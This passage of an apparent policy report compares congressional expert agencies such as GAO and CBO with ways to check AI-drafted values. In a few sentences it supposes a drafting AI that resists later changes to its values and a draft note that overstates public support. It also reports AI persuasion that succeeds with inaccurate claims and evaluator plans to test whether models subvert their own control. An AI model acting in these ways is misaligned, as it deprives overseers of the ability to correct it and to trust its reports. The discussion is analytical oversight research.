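Across the different kinds of research, expertise has the most effect on people who already have some reason to use it. Well-paid state legislatures wrote longer instructions only when they opposed the governor, and briefed legislators signed bills mainly from sponsors they already tended to support. Studies of committees likewise found staff looking for analysis that would help their side.

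The two studies differ on how willing legislators are to change their minds. In Zelizer's experiment, every legislator accepted a meeting and many seem to have acted on what they heard, whereas Weiss's interviews suggest that committees often decide first and look for support afterwards. Much of the difference may come from the topics involved. Few legislators have a settled view on credit limits for scholarship students, but most have one on taxes or missile defence by the time a committee takes them up. The drafting error is some evidence of real learning, because legislators who only wanted arguments for a popular veterans' bill would have ignored it.

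The evidence on party differences also conflicts. Discussion narrowed the gap between the parties in the first-term members' caucus, but the citation study found a wide gap in committees. New members meeting in a bipartisan group have little to lose by listening to each other. A committee's majority, which controls the committee's reports and most of its witnesses, has more reason to collect evidence for its own side.

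None of the experiments can show what a permanent staff would do over many years. Zelizer's briefings lasted about three weeks and described bills that others had already written. If a department knew that analysts would examine its plans every year, it might prepare them more carefully or, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, put less work into them. A trial that briefs some legislators and not others would miss both effects, because the department's draft would be the same for everyone. The studies of executive orders and Medicaid laws could in principle detect such effects, but they cannot separate them from the effects of other differences between strong and weak legislatures.

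### Did anyone decide better?

Nearly all this research measures attention or behaviour, through signatures, words, executive orders, citations and survey answers, rather than the quality of decisions. A legislature with more analysts might write longer laws that work no better, or stop a president from issuing an order that would have done good. Researchers understandably avoid judging quality, because they would first have to say what the right decision was, and the parties disagree about that.

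The Brazilian experiment comes closest to showing that decisions improved, because earlier trials had shown that the reminder letters increased tax payments. A mayor who adopted them was therefore probably making a better decision, at least for the town's finances. But the researchers could conclude this only because they chose an unusually simple policy.

The veterans' bill with the drafting error looks like another example. Zelizer briefed 21 legislators on it, and 16 of them voted for it, compared with 51 of the other 55. He finds it reassuring that learning about a flaw could make legislators withhold support. But the sponsor corrected the error between the briefings and the final vote, so some of the briefed legislators apparently withheld support from a bill whose main flaw had already been fixed. They knew more about the first draft than their colleagues did, but that information was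 out of date by the time they voted, and a short follow-up note might have helped them more than the original briefing.

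## What keeps the checkers independent of those they check?

In the experiments reported in *Limits of Lobbying*, legislators listened more to non-partisan staff than to professional lobbyists. Staff keep that advantage only while legislators can trust them to be independent. A drafter who dislikes scrutiny can try to close the agency that checks the drafts, cut its budget, refuse it data or put a friendly official in charge.

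American law protects the four congressional agencies unevenly against these dangers:

| | CRS | GAO | CBO | OTA (until 1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The Librarian of Congress, whom the president appoints | The president, with the Senate's consent, for 15 years | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore, for four years | A board with six members from each party |
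| Who can remove the head | The Librarian | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified causes | Either chamber, by resolution | The board |
| Who sets the budget | Congress, within the Library's budget | Congress | Congress | Congress |
| Who may ask for work | Any member or committee | Mostly committees; the head can also start studies | Mostly committees | Committee chairs, the board and the director |
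| Right to the executive's data | On behalf of a committee | Yes, and the head can sue | Yes, with gaps such as some tax data | Yes, and the board could issue subpoenas |
| Published findings | General reports, but not answers to individual members | Nearly all, except secret material | Formal estimates, but not informal advice | Assessments the board had approved, and some background papers |

If the executive or the majority party appoints an agency's head, it can choose someone who will go easy on it. Because Congress votes on the agency's budget every year, members angered by one report can punish the whole agency. Limits on who may request studies can keep awkward questions from being examined, as when no chairman asked OTA to study the super collider. A right to data also does little for the checkers unless somebody enforces it.

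Publication lets outsiders check an agency's work and makes findings harder to suppress, but it does not cover private advice. If a committee chairman persuaded CBO's staff to soften an informal estimate while he was drafting a bill, nobody outside would know.

### Independent of the president, dependent on the majority

The law gives CBO's director very little protection from Congress. The Speaker and the president pro tempore must choose a director "without regard to political affiliation" (OpenJurist, *2 USC 601*), but both normally belong to their chamber's majority. Either chamber can dismiss the director on its own. The four-year term ends on January 3 of the year before a presidential election (PolicyRisk, *§601 Establishment*), so Swagel's ends in January 2027, just as Democrats take control of Congress. He can stay until they name a successor.

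CBO's record is better than this design would suggest. Neither chamber has ever dismissed a director. Republican leaders chose Keith Hall, an economist from George W. Bush's White House, as director in 2015, and two years later his office estimated that the Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance. Swagel, who had worked in Bush's Treasury, was director when CBO estimated that the 2025 tax law would cost $3.4 trillion.

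Career staff and published methods probably explain much of this. An estimate that suddenly departed from CBO's earlier ones would be easy to notice, and both parties expect to need credible figures when they are next in opposition. But an agency that answers to the majority will always find it harder to criticise the majority than the president, and hardest when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

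### Closing an agency or starving it

Congress has not abolished its other expert agencies as it did OTA, mainly because members use their work all the time and because both chambers must agree to a cut.

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would have cut GAO's budget from $811 million to $415.4 million for the next fiscal year, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 26*. GAO had asked for nearly $934 million. The cut did not become law, and GAO's budget stayed flat. Because GAO's costs are rising, a flat budget still shrinks the agency, as its falling staff numbers show. Freezing the budget also attracts much less opposition than halving it would.

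Germany's multi-year contract for technology assessment might protect analysts better than an annual vote does, at least until it comes up for renewal.

### Findings that bind nobody

GAO's dispute with the Trump administration is mostly about impoundment, the refusal to spend money that Congress has voted. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money.

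In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel spending so late in the fiscal year that the money expires on September 30, before the 45 days are over. Congress can then lose the spending it voted for without approving the cancellation. In September 2026, GAO said President Trump had broken the law by cancelling $810 million this way (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). By early December, GAO had found 12 violations of the act by his budget office, according to a count in IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026).

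Russell Vought, the budget director, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and based its legal judgments on whether a Democrat was president. He added that Congress had recently tried to cut GAO's budget for that reason. He had already told a conservative conference in 2025 that GAO was "something that shouldn't exist", according to The New Republic's *Russell Vought's Plan to Wreck the GAO for the Next 15 Years*.

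His charge of partisanship has some support. In 2021 GAO decided that President Biden's pause in building a wall on the Mexican border was a lawful delay, which many Republicans thought far too lenient. But GAO has ruled against Democrats too. It found in 2014 that President Obama's Defense Department had broken spending laws when it exchanged five Guantánamo prisoners for a captured American soldier, and in 2015 that his Environmental Protection Agency had used social media for covert propaganda. These cases are strong evidence that GAO does not always protect Democratic presidents. They are weaker evidence on impoundment, where reasonable lawyers can disagree about when a delay becomes a refusal to spend. Counting the violations GAO has found under each president cannot settle whether it is biased either, because the Trump administration has withheld money far more openly than its predecessors.

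The administration also argues that GAO has no authority over the executive, because it belongs to the legislature. This argument draws on the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Bowsher v. Synar*. A 1985 law had set limits on the deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed a limit, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, would specify spending cuts and the president would have to order them. The Court struck down this arrangement by 7 to 2. It reasoned that Congress controls any officer it can remove, and that it cannot give such an officer the job of carrying out the law. Justice Byron White objected that the threat of removal was slight, since removal required a joint resolution, which needs either the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers. Under the decision, GAO can still investigate and give its opinion, but it cannot order a department to spend money.

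GAO can, however, ask a court to give that order, because the 1974 act lets the comptroller general sue for the release of withheld funds. GAO has sued once, in 1975, and the administration released the money before a judge ruled. The Supreme Court indicated in autumn 2025 that nobody else could sue under the act, and members of both parties have urged GAO to sue, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general?*, which summarises Politico's reporting. By November 2026 GAO had still not gone to court. It might well lose if it did, because courts have never settled whether *Bowsher* allows an officer of Congress to enforce a spending law.

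### Refusing to answer

The executive can also stop cooperating with auditors. Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees GAO, said in November 2026 that the White House budget office had refused to cooperate with several GAO audits. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* calls this a common tactic across the administration.

GAO has a stronger legal right to records than the other agencies, but it has had trouble enforcing that right in court. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force's meetings. A federal judge ruled that the comptroller general, who heads GAO, had no standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law restating GAO's right to sue for records, but a lawsuit may still end too late for the records to inform the decision they were needed for.

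Analysts have sometimes had more success when they could work without the executive's records, as with Canada's fighter jets and Carter's paper on missile defence. This is possible when checking a cost estimate or an engineering claim, but not when only the department knows what happened, as with private meetings or the reasons for withholding a payment. Congress could then make some of the department's money conditional on handing over the records, but the president's own party is unlikely to vote for that.

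### A budget official to lead the auditors

Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general ended in December 2025. He had arranged for Orice Williams Brown, an experienced member of GAO's staff, to lead the agency until it had a permanent head. On November 16, 2026, two weeks after an election in which Republicans lost control of Congress, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at the White House budget office. If the Senate confirmed him, Ueland would be in charge of judging whether an office he had helped to run had broken the law.

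Congress had tried to make such a choice difficult. A 1980 law sets up a ten-member commission of congressional leaders whenever the post is vacant, and the commission must recommend at least three people to the president. National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General* describes its purpose as safeguarding GAO's independence through cooperation between the parties, the chambers and the branches. Its history is less tidy, as Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, recounts:

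| Vacancy | What the commission did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Met and agreed on eight names | President Reagan chose Charles Bowsher from the list |
| 1996–1998 | Interviewed candidates, then split into two party lists | President Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both lists and his own |
| 2008–2010 | Interviewed about 20 candidates, then split into two party lists | President Obama chose Dodaro, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously |
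| 2025–2026 | Never met | President Trump chose Ueland |

Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chaired the Senate committee, asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until eight the next morning. He said Democrats had known about the vacancy "for months and months and months", and that the parties had sent separate lists last time too. The parties did send separate lists that time, but they had drawn them up after more than a year of work.

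*Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, says that the commission's six Republicans submitted three names (a medical equipment executive, a congressional aide and Ueland), although critics often say that Trump acted without any list. It also points out that the law does not explicitly require the parties to agree.

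The 1980 law had this weakness from the beginning. A party that controls both chambers gets six of the ten seats, so the other party's influence depends on the majority's willingness to hold meetings and interviews. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, objected that "we have chosen to look the other way on our own law", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*.

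### What Ueland told the Senate

At his hearing on November 19, Ueland said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He told senators that he had spoken to Vought about the job only once, to say he wanted it. He thought his time at the budget office would help him at GAO. He graded GAO's performance as "medium" because 30 items remained on its list of high-risk government activities. He disagreed with Vought about whether GAO should exist, and promised to resist interference and to consult GAO's lawyers about which cases he should stay out of.

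He was much less forthcoming about impoundment. He said he had deliberately not read GAO's findings against his own office, to avoid prejudging them. In written answers he called himself "not conversant" with the legal questions and suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify the president's powers. That could be proper caution in someone about to inherit open cases, but it is harder to accept from a senior official of the accused office, who could have been expected to read the findings for the job he already had.

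Ueland's supporters had a reasonable case. He had spent decades working for senators, including as chief of staff to a majority leader, and he knew how the executive manages its money. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, called him straightforward and fair, although he was not sure that the White House had followed "the entire spirit of the law". Hall and Swagel also show that people who have served a Republican president can publish findings that Republicans dislike. But both had left the Bush administration years before they went to CBO. Ueland would move directly from the administration to GAO while GAO had about two dozen inquiries open into the administration's spending.

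Ueland's stepping aside from decisions about his former office would not entirely solve the problem, because GAO would then have no confirmed head in its most important dispute. If he did take part, he might be judging his own work, and he would decide whether GAO sued.

More than 20 former inspectors general opposed Ueland, according to WFTV, and 540 former GAO employees signed a letter to the committee. They argued that a leader whom one party considered partisan would make even GAO's best evidence easy to dismiss, as FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports. That perception would do damage even if Ueland were scrupulously fair, because members of Congress must decide whether to believe GAO's reports, and most cannot check them.

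### A nomination without a vote

The committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 along party lines on December 1. Senate leaders hoped to confirm him quickly in a group with other nominees. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, blocked this (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). Tillis called Ueland a "wonderful human being" but complained that nobody had consulted the Democrats.

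John Curtis of Utah, another Republican doubter, changed his mind after receiving assurances about GAO's independence. By December 4 the full Senate had not voted, and Republican leaders had to decide whether to spend some of their last weeks in the majority on a separate debate, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). If they run out of time, Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for a nominee both parties can support.

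The Senate's right to refuse its consent had delayed Ueland so far, because a few members of the president's party were willing to use it. Several of them were leaving Congress and had little to fear from the president. The commission, which Congress designed for this purpose, had made almost no difference.

The long term of office protects a comptroller general from a president who dislikes an audit, but it would equally protect one who was too close to a president, and Ueland could then stay until 2041. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) reports a suggestion that Democrats could remove him in 2029 if they held both chambers and the White House. They would still have to show one of the causes listed in the law, such as neglect of duty. If they interpreted those causes too broadly, later majorities could do the same to remove a comptroller general who was doing the job well.

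### The Librarian's dismissal

CRS had a similar scare in May 2025, when President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, about a year before the end of her ten-year term. His press secretary said Hayden had promoted diversity programmes and put unsuitable books for children in the library. The White House then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, acting librarian. The Library's staff did not accept his appointment and kept working under Robert Newlen, Hayden's deputy.

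This mattered to CRS because the Librarian appoints its director. An acting librarian from the Justice Department could have replaced the director and perhaps read the confidential questions that members send to CRS. If so, a senator who asked CRS for help preparing an investigation of that department would have been revealing the plans to it. No public evidence suggests that the administration obtained any of these questions.

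The president's legal position was stronger than the name "Library of Congress" suggests, because the Library also runs the copyright system, which is executive work. A federal appeals court said in 2012 that a president could remove the Librarian at will, so CRS depends on an official whom the president can dismiss, even though it works only for Congress. CRS has a legal guarantee of independence in its research, but in 2025 its independence depended less on that guarantee than on librarians who refused to take orders from Blanche and members of both parties who wanted Congress to have a say. Having Congress appoint the director of CRS would be a more dependable safeguard.

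### Should Congress choose its own?

The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* argues that the president should have no role in choosing the head of an agency that audits the executive for Congress. A House bill of the late 1990s would have let the ten-member commission appoint the comptroller general by majority vote, without the president or the Senate. In 2023, Congress took over the appointment of another of its officers, the Architect of the Capitol, and gave it to a commission of its own leaders. Congress would also appoint the technology adviser proposed in July 2026.

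Such a change would stop a president from sending his own official to lead GAO against Congress's wishes. But it might not have stopped Ueland. Six of the commission's ten members had put his name forward, and under the 1990s bill those six could have appointed him themselves in November 2026. Tillis was not on the commission, so he would have had no vote to withhold.

A rule that required support from both parties would deal with this, but it could lead to long vacancies. The parties took more than two years to replace Bowsher and about as long to replace Walker. A vacancy does less harm if the departing head can name an experienced deputy to run the agency, as Dodaro did, than if the president can choose a temporary replacement. But an acting head may hesitate to challenge the executive in court.

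A comptroller general chosen by Congress alone would probably also face a legal objection to suing over withheld funds. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials appointed by Congress could not bring lawsuits to enforce election law, because enforcement is an executive task. Congress may therefore have to choose between an auditor selected without the president and one who might be able to sue the president. Giving up the power to sue looks like the smaller loss, because GAO has sued over impoundment only once in half a century, while its audits and legal opinions inform Congress every week. But if the Supreme Court has left GAO as the only party that can sue, Congress would first need to give that right to somebody else.

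## What would people need to know to approve values drafted by an AI?

Nobody appears to have held a vote yet on values drafted by an AI. But researchers proposed the idea more than 20 years ago, and AI companies have since tried parts of it, so there is some evidence besides the comparison with legislatures.

### The Last Judge

The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It would have a very powerful AI work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they would like to be. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

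Most moral questions would take the AI much further from what people now say. Yudkowsky called this gap "distance". At a short distance, people would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The people approving the values could judge a short-distance conclusion by hearing the reasons for it, but they could accept a long-distance one only by trusting whoever worked it out.

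Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He worried that Americans in 1800, if shown their country in 2000, might have vetoed two centuries of change because interracial marriage disgusted them. But he also thought nobody should trust an AI with a task until they had seen it do the task better than they could. He left open whether a judge would be necessary. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the whole scheme only to people who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue complicated goals.

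People who rejected every AI-drafted value that shocked them would block moral progress, but ignoring their shock could mean missing a terrible mistake. To tell progress from a mistake, they would need to know why the AI reached its conclusion, which the conclusion alone would not reveal. If they can only approve or reject a draft, the AI also has sole control over which options they consider.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this step ratification and proposed giving the ratifier much more to look at. Developers would first build an AI that only answered questions, then ask it what a more powerful system would do if they switched it on. It might produce pictures of the future, statistics on well-being and biographies of typical people, and point out things nobody had thought to ask about. Bostrom thought this preview could reveal a disastrous error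 before the more powerful system was switched on. He also worried that factions that would have accepted an impartial process might fight over it once they could see who would win.

A preview like this would mainly supply facts. Someone would still have to choose which lives and statistics to show, and Sclove's objection that neutral-looking reports contain hidden value judgments would apply to those choices too.

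### Who writes the values now?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their AI models should behave, and both train their models to follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document for Anthropic's AI model Claude, lists "several Claude models" among its authors, but the web edition credits Amanda Askell with most of the text. The document describes Anthropic's own intentions, which no outside body had to approve.

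Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight above its own ethical judgment, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training could produce a model with harmful values or mistaken views. The same risk is a good reason to check values drafted by an AI. A model with a subtle flaw might well draft principles with the same flaw, and its explanation of them would show no sign of deceit.

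Outsiders may find Claude's constitution hard to check, because Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and preferred precision to accessibility. Shany objects in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thought the public could not follow the document, it should have produced a version they could.

OpenAI wrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the result. The public can comment but has no vote. OpenAI argues that people need to keep debating these rules because greater intelligence does not settle which trade-offs a model should make. A model whose only rule was to be helpful and safe would have to decide for itself what that meant.

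The company also revises the document often, so a person's approval of the whole text would soon be out of date. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how its models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises, and added a section on being clear about what the models can do.

Two experiments gave outsiders a larger part. In one, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Researchers then removed duplicates, merged similar statements and reworded the rest for training. About half the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias in tests.

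Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to AI drafting with their "Habermas Machine", described in *Science* in 2024. British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system showed the group the statements with the best predicted rankings, participants criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time.

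| | Who drafted | Who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (proposal) | An AI, from its model of humanity's wishes | Perhaps one judge, by yes or no |
| Bostrom's ratification (proposal) | An AI | Its operators, after seeing another AI's forecast |
| Claude's constitution | Mostly Anthropic staff, with contributions from Claude models | Anthropic |
| Model Spec | OpenAI staff | OpenAI staff from several departments |
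| Collective Constitutional AI | Members of the public, then researchers | The public voted on single statements, not on the final text |
| Habermas Machine | Two language models working from participants' opinions | The participants, by rating and ranking |

In the Habermas Machine experiments, an AI drafted statements and the people affected judged them, but the statements were short and bound nobody. Tessler and colleagues also warned that the system did not check facts. Another reason for caution about the 56 percent is that the system selected statements it predicted people would like, so their approval shows that it did this well, not that the statements were true or wise.

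### One clause and five checks

Suppose an AI drafts a clause under which assistants in hospitals and care homes should follow the wishes a patient recorded while they could still decide for themselves, if those conflict with the patient's present wishes. In a note to the people ratifying the clause, the AI adds that people's wishes about treatment rarely change, that 72 percent of the 2,000 people it consulted thought earlier wishes should count, and that assistants would seldom need the clause.

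It would affect, for example, a woman with dementia who wrote years ago that she wanted no antibiotics once she stopped recognising her family. She now has pneumonia, seems happy most days and asks for something to make her better. A nurse tells the assistant to draft her care plan.

The ratifiers would first want to know whether the note's factual claims are true, and checking that is ordinary work for a research service like CRS. Its analysts would find some support for the claim about stable wishes. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences about end-of-life treatment were usually stable, especially among people who had planned for it. But people can report their preferences only while they can still answer questions, so the review is weak evidence about patients with advanced dementia. The analysts would also look up the law. In England, for example, a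 written refusal of treatment stops being valid if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it, and lawyers have argued over whether that includes things done after losing mental capacity.

An auditor would need to check whether the clause follows from what people said, because someone can think that earlier wishes should "count" without thinking that they should decide the matter. The auditor could draw 200 of the 1,440 favourable answers at random and read them in full. If only 70 of those 200 people wanted the earlier wishes to prevail, the clause would have the support of about 25 percent of those consulted, rather than 72 percent. The sample is small, but the true figure would very probably lie between 20 and 30 percent.

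An auditor could not do this for coherent extrapolated volition, because there is no record of what improved versions of people would have said. The best substitute would be to explain the clause to some of the people consulted and ask whether it is what they meant. This would test Yudkowsky's short-distance conclusions and perhaps some of the medium ones.

Predicting how a trained system would behave is most like CBO's scoring of a bill. The analysts would have an advantage over CBO, which never sees the same economy with and without a bill. AI developers can train one copy of a model with the clause and one without it, then give both the same cases, much as Anthropic did with the public's rules.

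The comparison would have to cover more than patients. Anthropic reports that training a model on even narrow behaviour often changes it broadly. For instance, a model taught always to recommend professional help might generally start to put protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to. A model trained on the dementia clause might start resisting healthy people who change their minds about a diet or a savings plan.

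Tests also miss rare failures. If a model handles 1,000 test cases without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, which would affect about 300 patients in every 100,000 such conflicts. This estimate assumes the test cases resemble real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, doubts that they usually do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), he says it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

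A technology assessor like OTA would look for what the draft left out, including other options for the assistant. It could follow the patient's present wishes as long as she seems content, ask a relative she named in advance, or explain the conflict to her doctors and leave the decision to them. When people record their wishes, they could also state whether those wishes should override later ones. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following earlier wishes because people care about how their lives go as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, answered that a patient who no longer cares about this still has an interest in present comfort and pleasure. Ratifiers who had read only the AI's note might not know that there was an opposing argument. Learning about it would be of limited use unless they could also amend the clause.

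Finally, people would need to ask who gains from the values. A care home saves money when patients refuse treatment, and an AI company might find a written rule easier to defend in court than a judgment about each patient. The AI that drafted the values could also have something like an interest. If it generalised the idea that earlier, considered wishes outrank present ones, it might treat people's original approval of its values as a reason to resist later attempts to change them. This is speculative, but evaluators look for related behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the control or alignment of themselves or their successors.

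The times below are rough estimates based on how long the congressional agencies and AI evaluators take to do similar work. The last column gives the main reasons to think each check would help.

| Check | Closest body | Skills | Access | Time | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the factual claims true? | Research service | Medicine, law, statistics | The drafter's sources | 2 to 6 weeks | Legislatures, and AI persuasion experiments |
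| Does the clause follow from what people said? | Auditor | Auditing, survey research | Every original answer, and each step in summarising them | 1 to 3 months | Inference from legislatures |
| How would a trained system behave? | Budget office | Machine learning, nursing, medicine | The model, its training data and the means to retrain it | 4 to 6 months | AI evidence |
| What did the draft leave out? | Technology assessor | Ethics, law, experience of dementia care | Rejected drafts | 1 to 2 years | Inference from legislatures |
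| Who gains? | Auditor | Finance, investigation, AI safety research | Contracts, funding and records of the model's reasoning | 1 to 3 months | Mostly inference from legislatures |

Nobody approving a document as long as Claude's constitution could spend this much time on every clause. They would have to choose a few to examine closely, as OTA chose the few assumptions on which the missile shield depended, and the drafter should not make that choice for them.

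### No plus or minus sign

A sceptic could accept all five checks and still object that they don't show whether the clause is right. CBO can compare its projected deficit with the actual one, but no agency will ever publish figures to check the clause against.

There is no neutral starting point to compare the clause with either. Without it, the assistant would still have to write something in the woman's care plan, and it would fall back on its training. That training might well favour her present wishes, because developers usually train assistants to help the person making the request. "No change" would therefore be another moral position that nobody had voted on.

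CBO's budget baseline is also a convention. When Senate Republicans preferred a different one for the 2025 tax law, CBO published estimates under both. Analysts of AI-drafted values could likewise report results against several baselines. For example, they might report that in 1,000 test cases the assistant advised withholding treatment 600 times under the clause, compared with 400 times when it deferred to a relative and 150 times when it followed the patient's present wishes.

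This helps, but it does not fully answer the sceptic. Both sides in the tax dispute agreed that a larger deficit was a cost, whereas here people disagree about what to count as a cost. Suppose the woman takes the antibiotics and lives for eight more contented months. People who side with her present self will count those months as a gain, while people who side with her earlier self may count them as what she was trying to prevent. An analyst can report the eight months but cannot settle whether they are a gain or a cost.

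So nobody could give values a single total, as CBO does when it scores a bill. The objection applies much less to most of the other work. Analysts who disagree about dementia could still agree on whether 25 or 72 percent of people supported the clause, and on how often a trained model applies it to the wrong patients. They would have to say clearly where such findings end and moral judgment begins, as Carter partly did in his paper on missile defence.

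### Are there experts on right and wrong?

If ratifiers have to make that judgment, they might still want help from someone better at it. Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that moral philosophers have advantages over other people because they have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can think about moral problems full-time. An AI system might have the same advantages to a much greater degree.

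Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders, and found that the order swayed the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. This suggests that skill in moral argument does not guarantee consistent moral judgment. Being swayed by order is only one kind of error, though, and an AI may not make it.

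Recognising an expert is a harder problem. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains. But the philosopher Michael Cholbi pointed out in 2007 that people who need a moral expert are badly placed to identify one, because they would have to know which moral answers are correct. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, slightly above advice from the New York Times' ethics columnist. Their ratings show which advice they found more convincing, but popularity is a poor guide to which advice was better.

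Philosophers also disagree about whether people should defer to a moral expert even if they can find one. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that we should aim to understand why something is right, and that accepting an answer does not give us this understanding. A ratifier who voted for the clause only because an AI recommended it could not explain it to the woman's daughter or tell when a new case fell outside its purpose. David Enoch replied to this kind of view in 2014 that if deferring makes you less likely to wrong somebody, refusing to defer puts your own moral achievement ahead of the person you might wrong. His argument fits the clause well because most ratifiers would be deciding about other people's treatment.

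Enoch's argument is persuasive if the ratifiers already have good reason to think that the adviser is more reliable than they are. But they may have no way to establish this, which is Cholbi's problem. They also need Hills's kind of understanding because they will have to notice when the clause is working badly and revise it. So it seems reasonable for them to rely on an AI to find contradictions and missing arguments, once they have checked a sample of its work, but not to let it decide which of the woman's two selves should prevail.

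An AI could perhaps earn more trust over time. Researchers could record its moral conclusions, give people the relevant facts and arguments, and see whether they came to agree after a few weeks' thought. If they usually did, that would be some reason to listen to the AI on harder questions. But the test works only if people agree because they thought the matter through, not because the AI talked them into it.

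### An AI that argues for its own draft

There is now good evidence that an AI could persuade people to approve values it had drafted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were paid to research them.

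The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, an AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

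The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could say. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

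This is the strongest direct evidence that someone other than the drafter should check the drafter's facts. Knowing the subject protected people only modestly. The AI's advantage over humans was 5.4 points among participants who knew a good deal about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Human analysts who spent months discussing a draft with the AI that wrote it might therefore be persuaded without noticing.

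When the researchers asked the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had disappeared. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This suggests leaving some months between the drafter's explanations and the vote, and limiting the explanations to a short written note, though neither idea has been tested. A delay would achieve little if people kept talking to the AI in the meantime. A short note may not be enough either, because even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion.

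The experiments differ from ratification in other ways. The participants were paid volunteers, the topics were ordinary policies, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. An AI instructed to explain a draft neutrally might sway people less, or it might sway them more if they trusted it as the draft's author.

### Getting inside the companies

Checking how a trained model behaves requires access that only its developer can give. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access an employee has, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Later that month the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

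So far, Anthropic has gone further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, have company computers, desks and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a report on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

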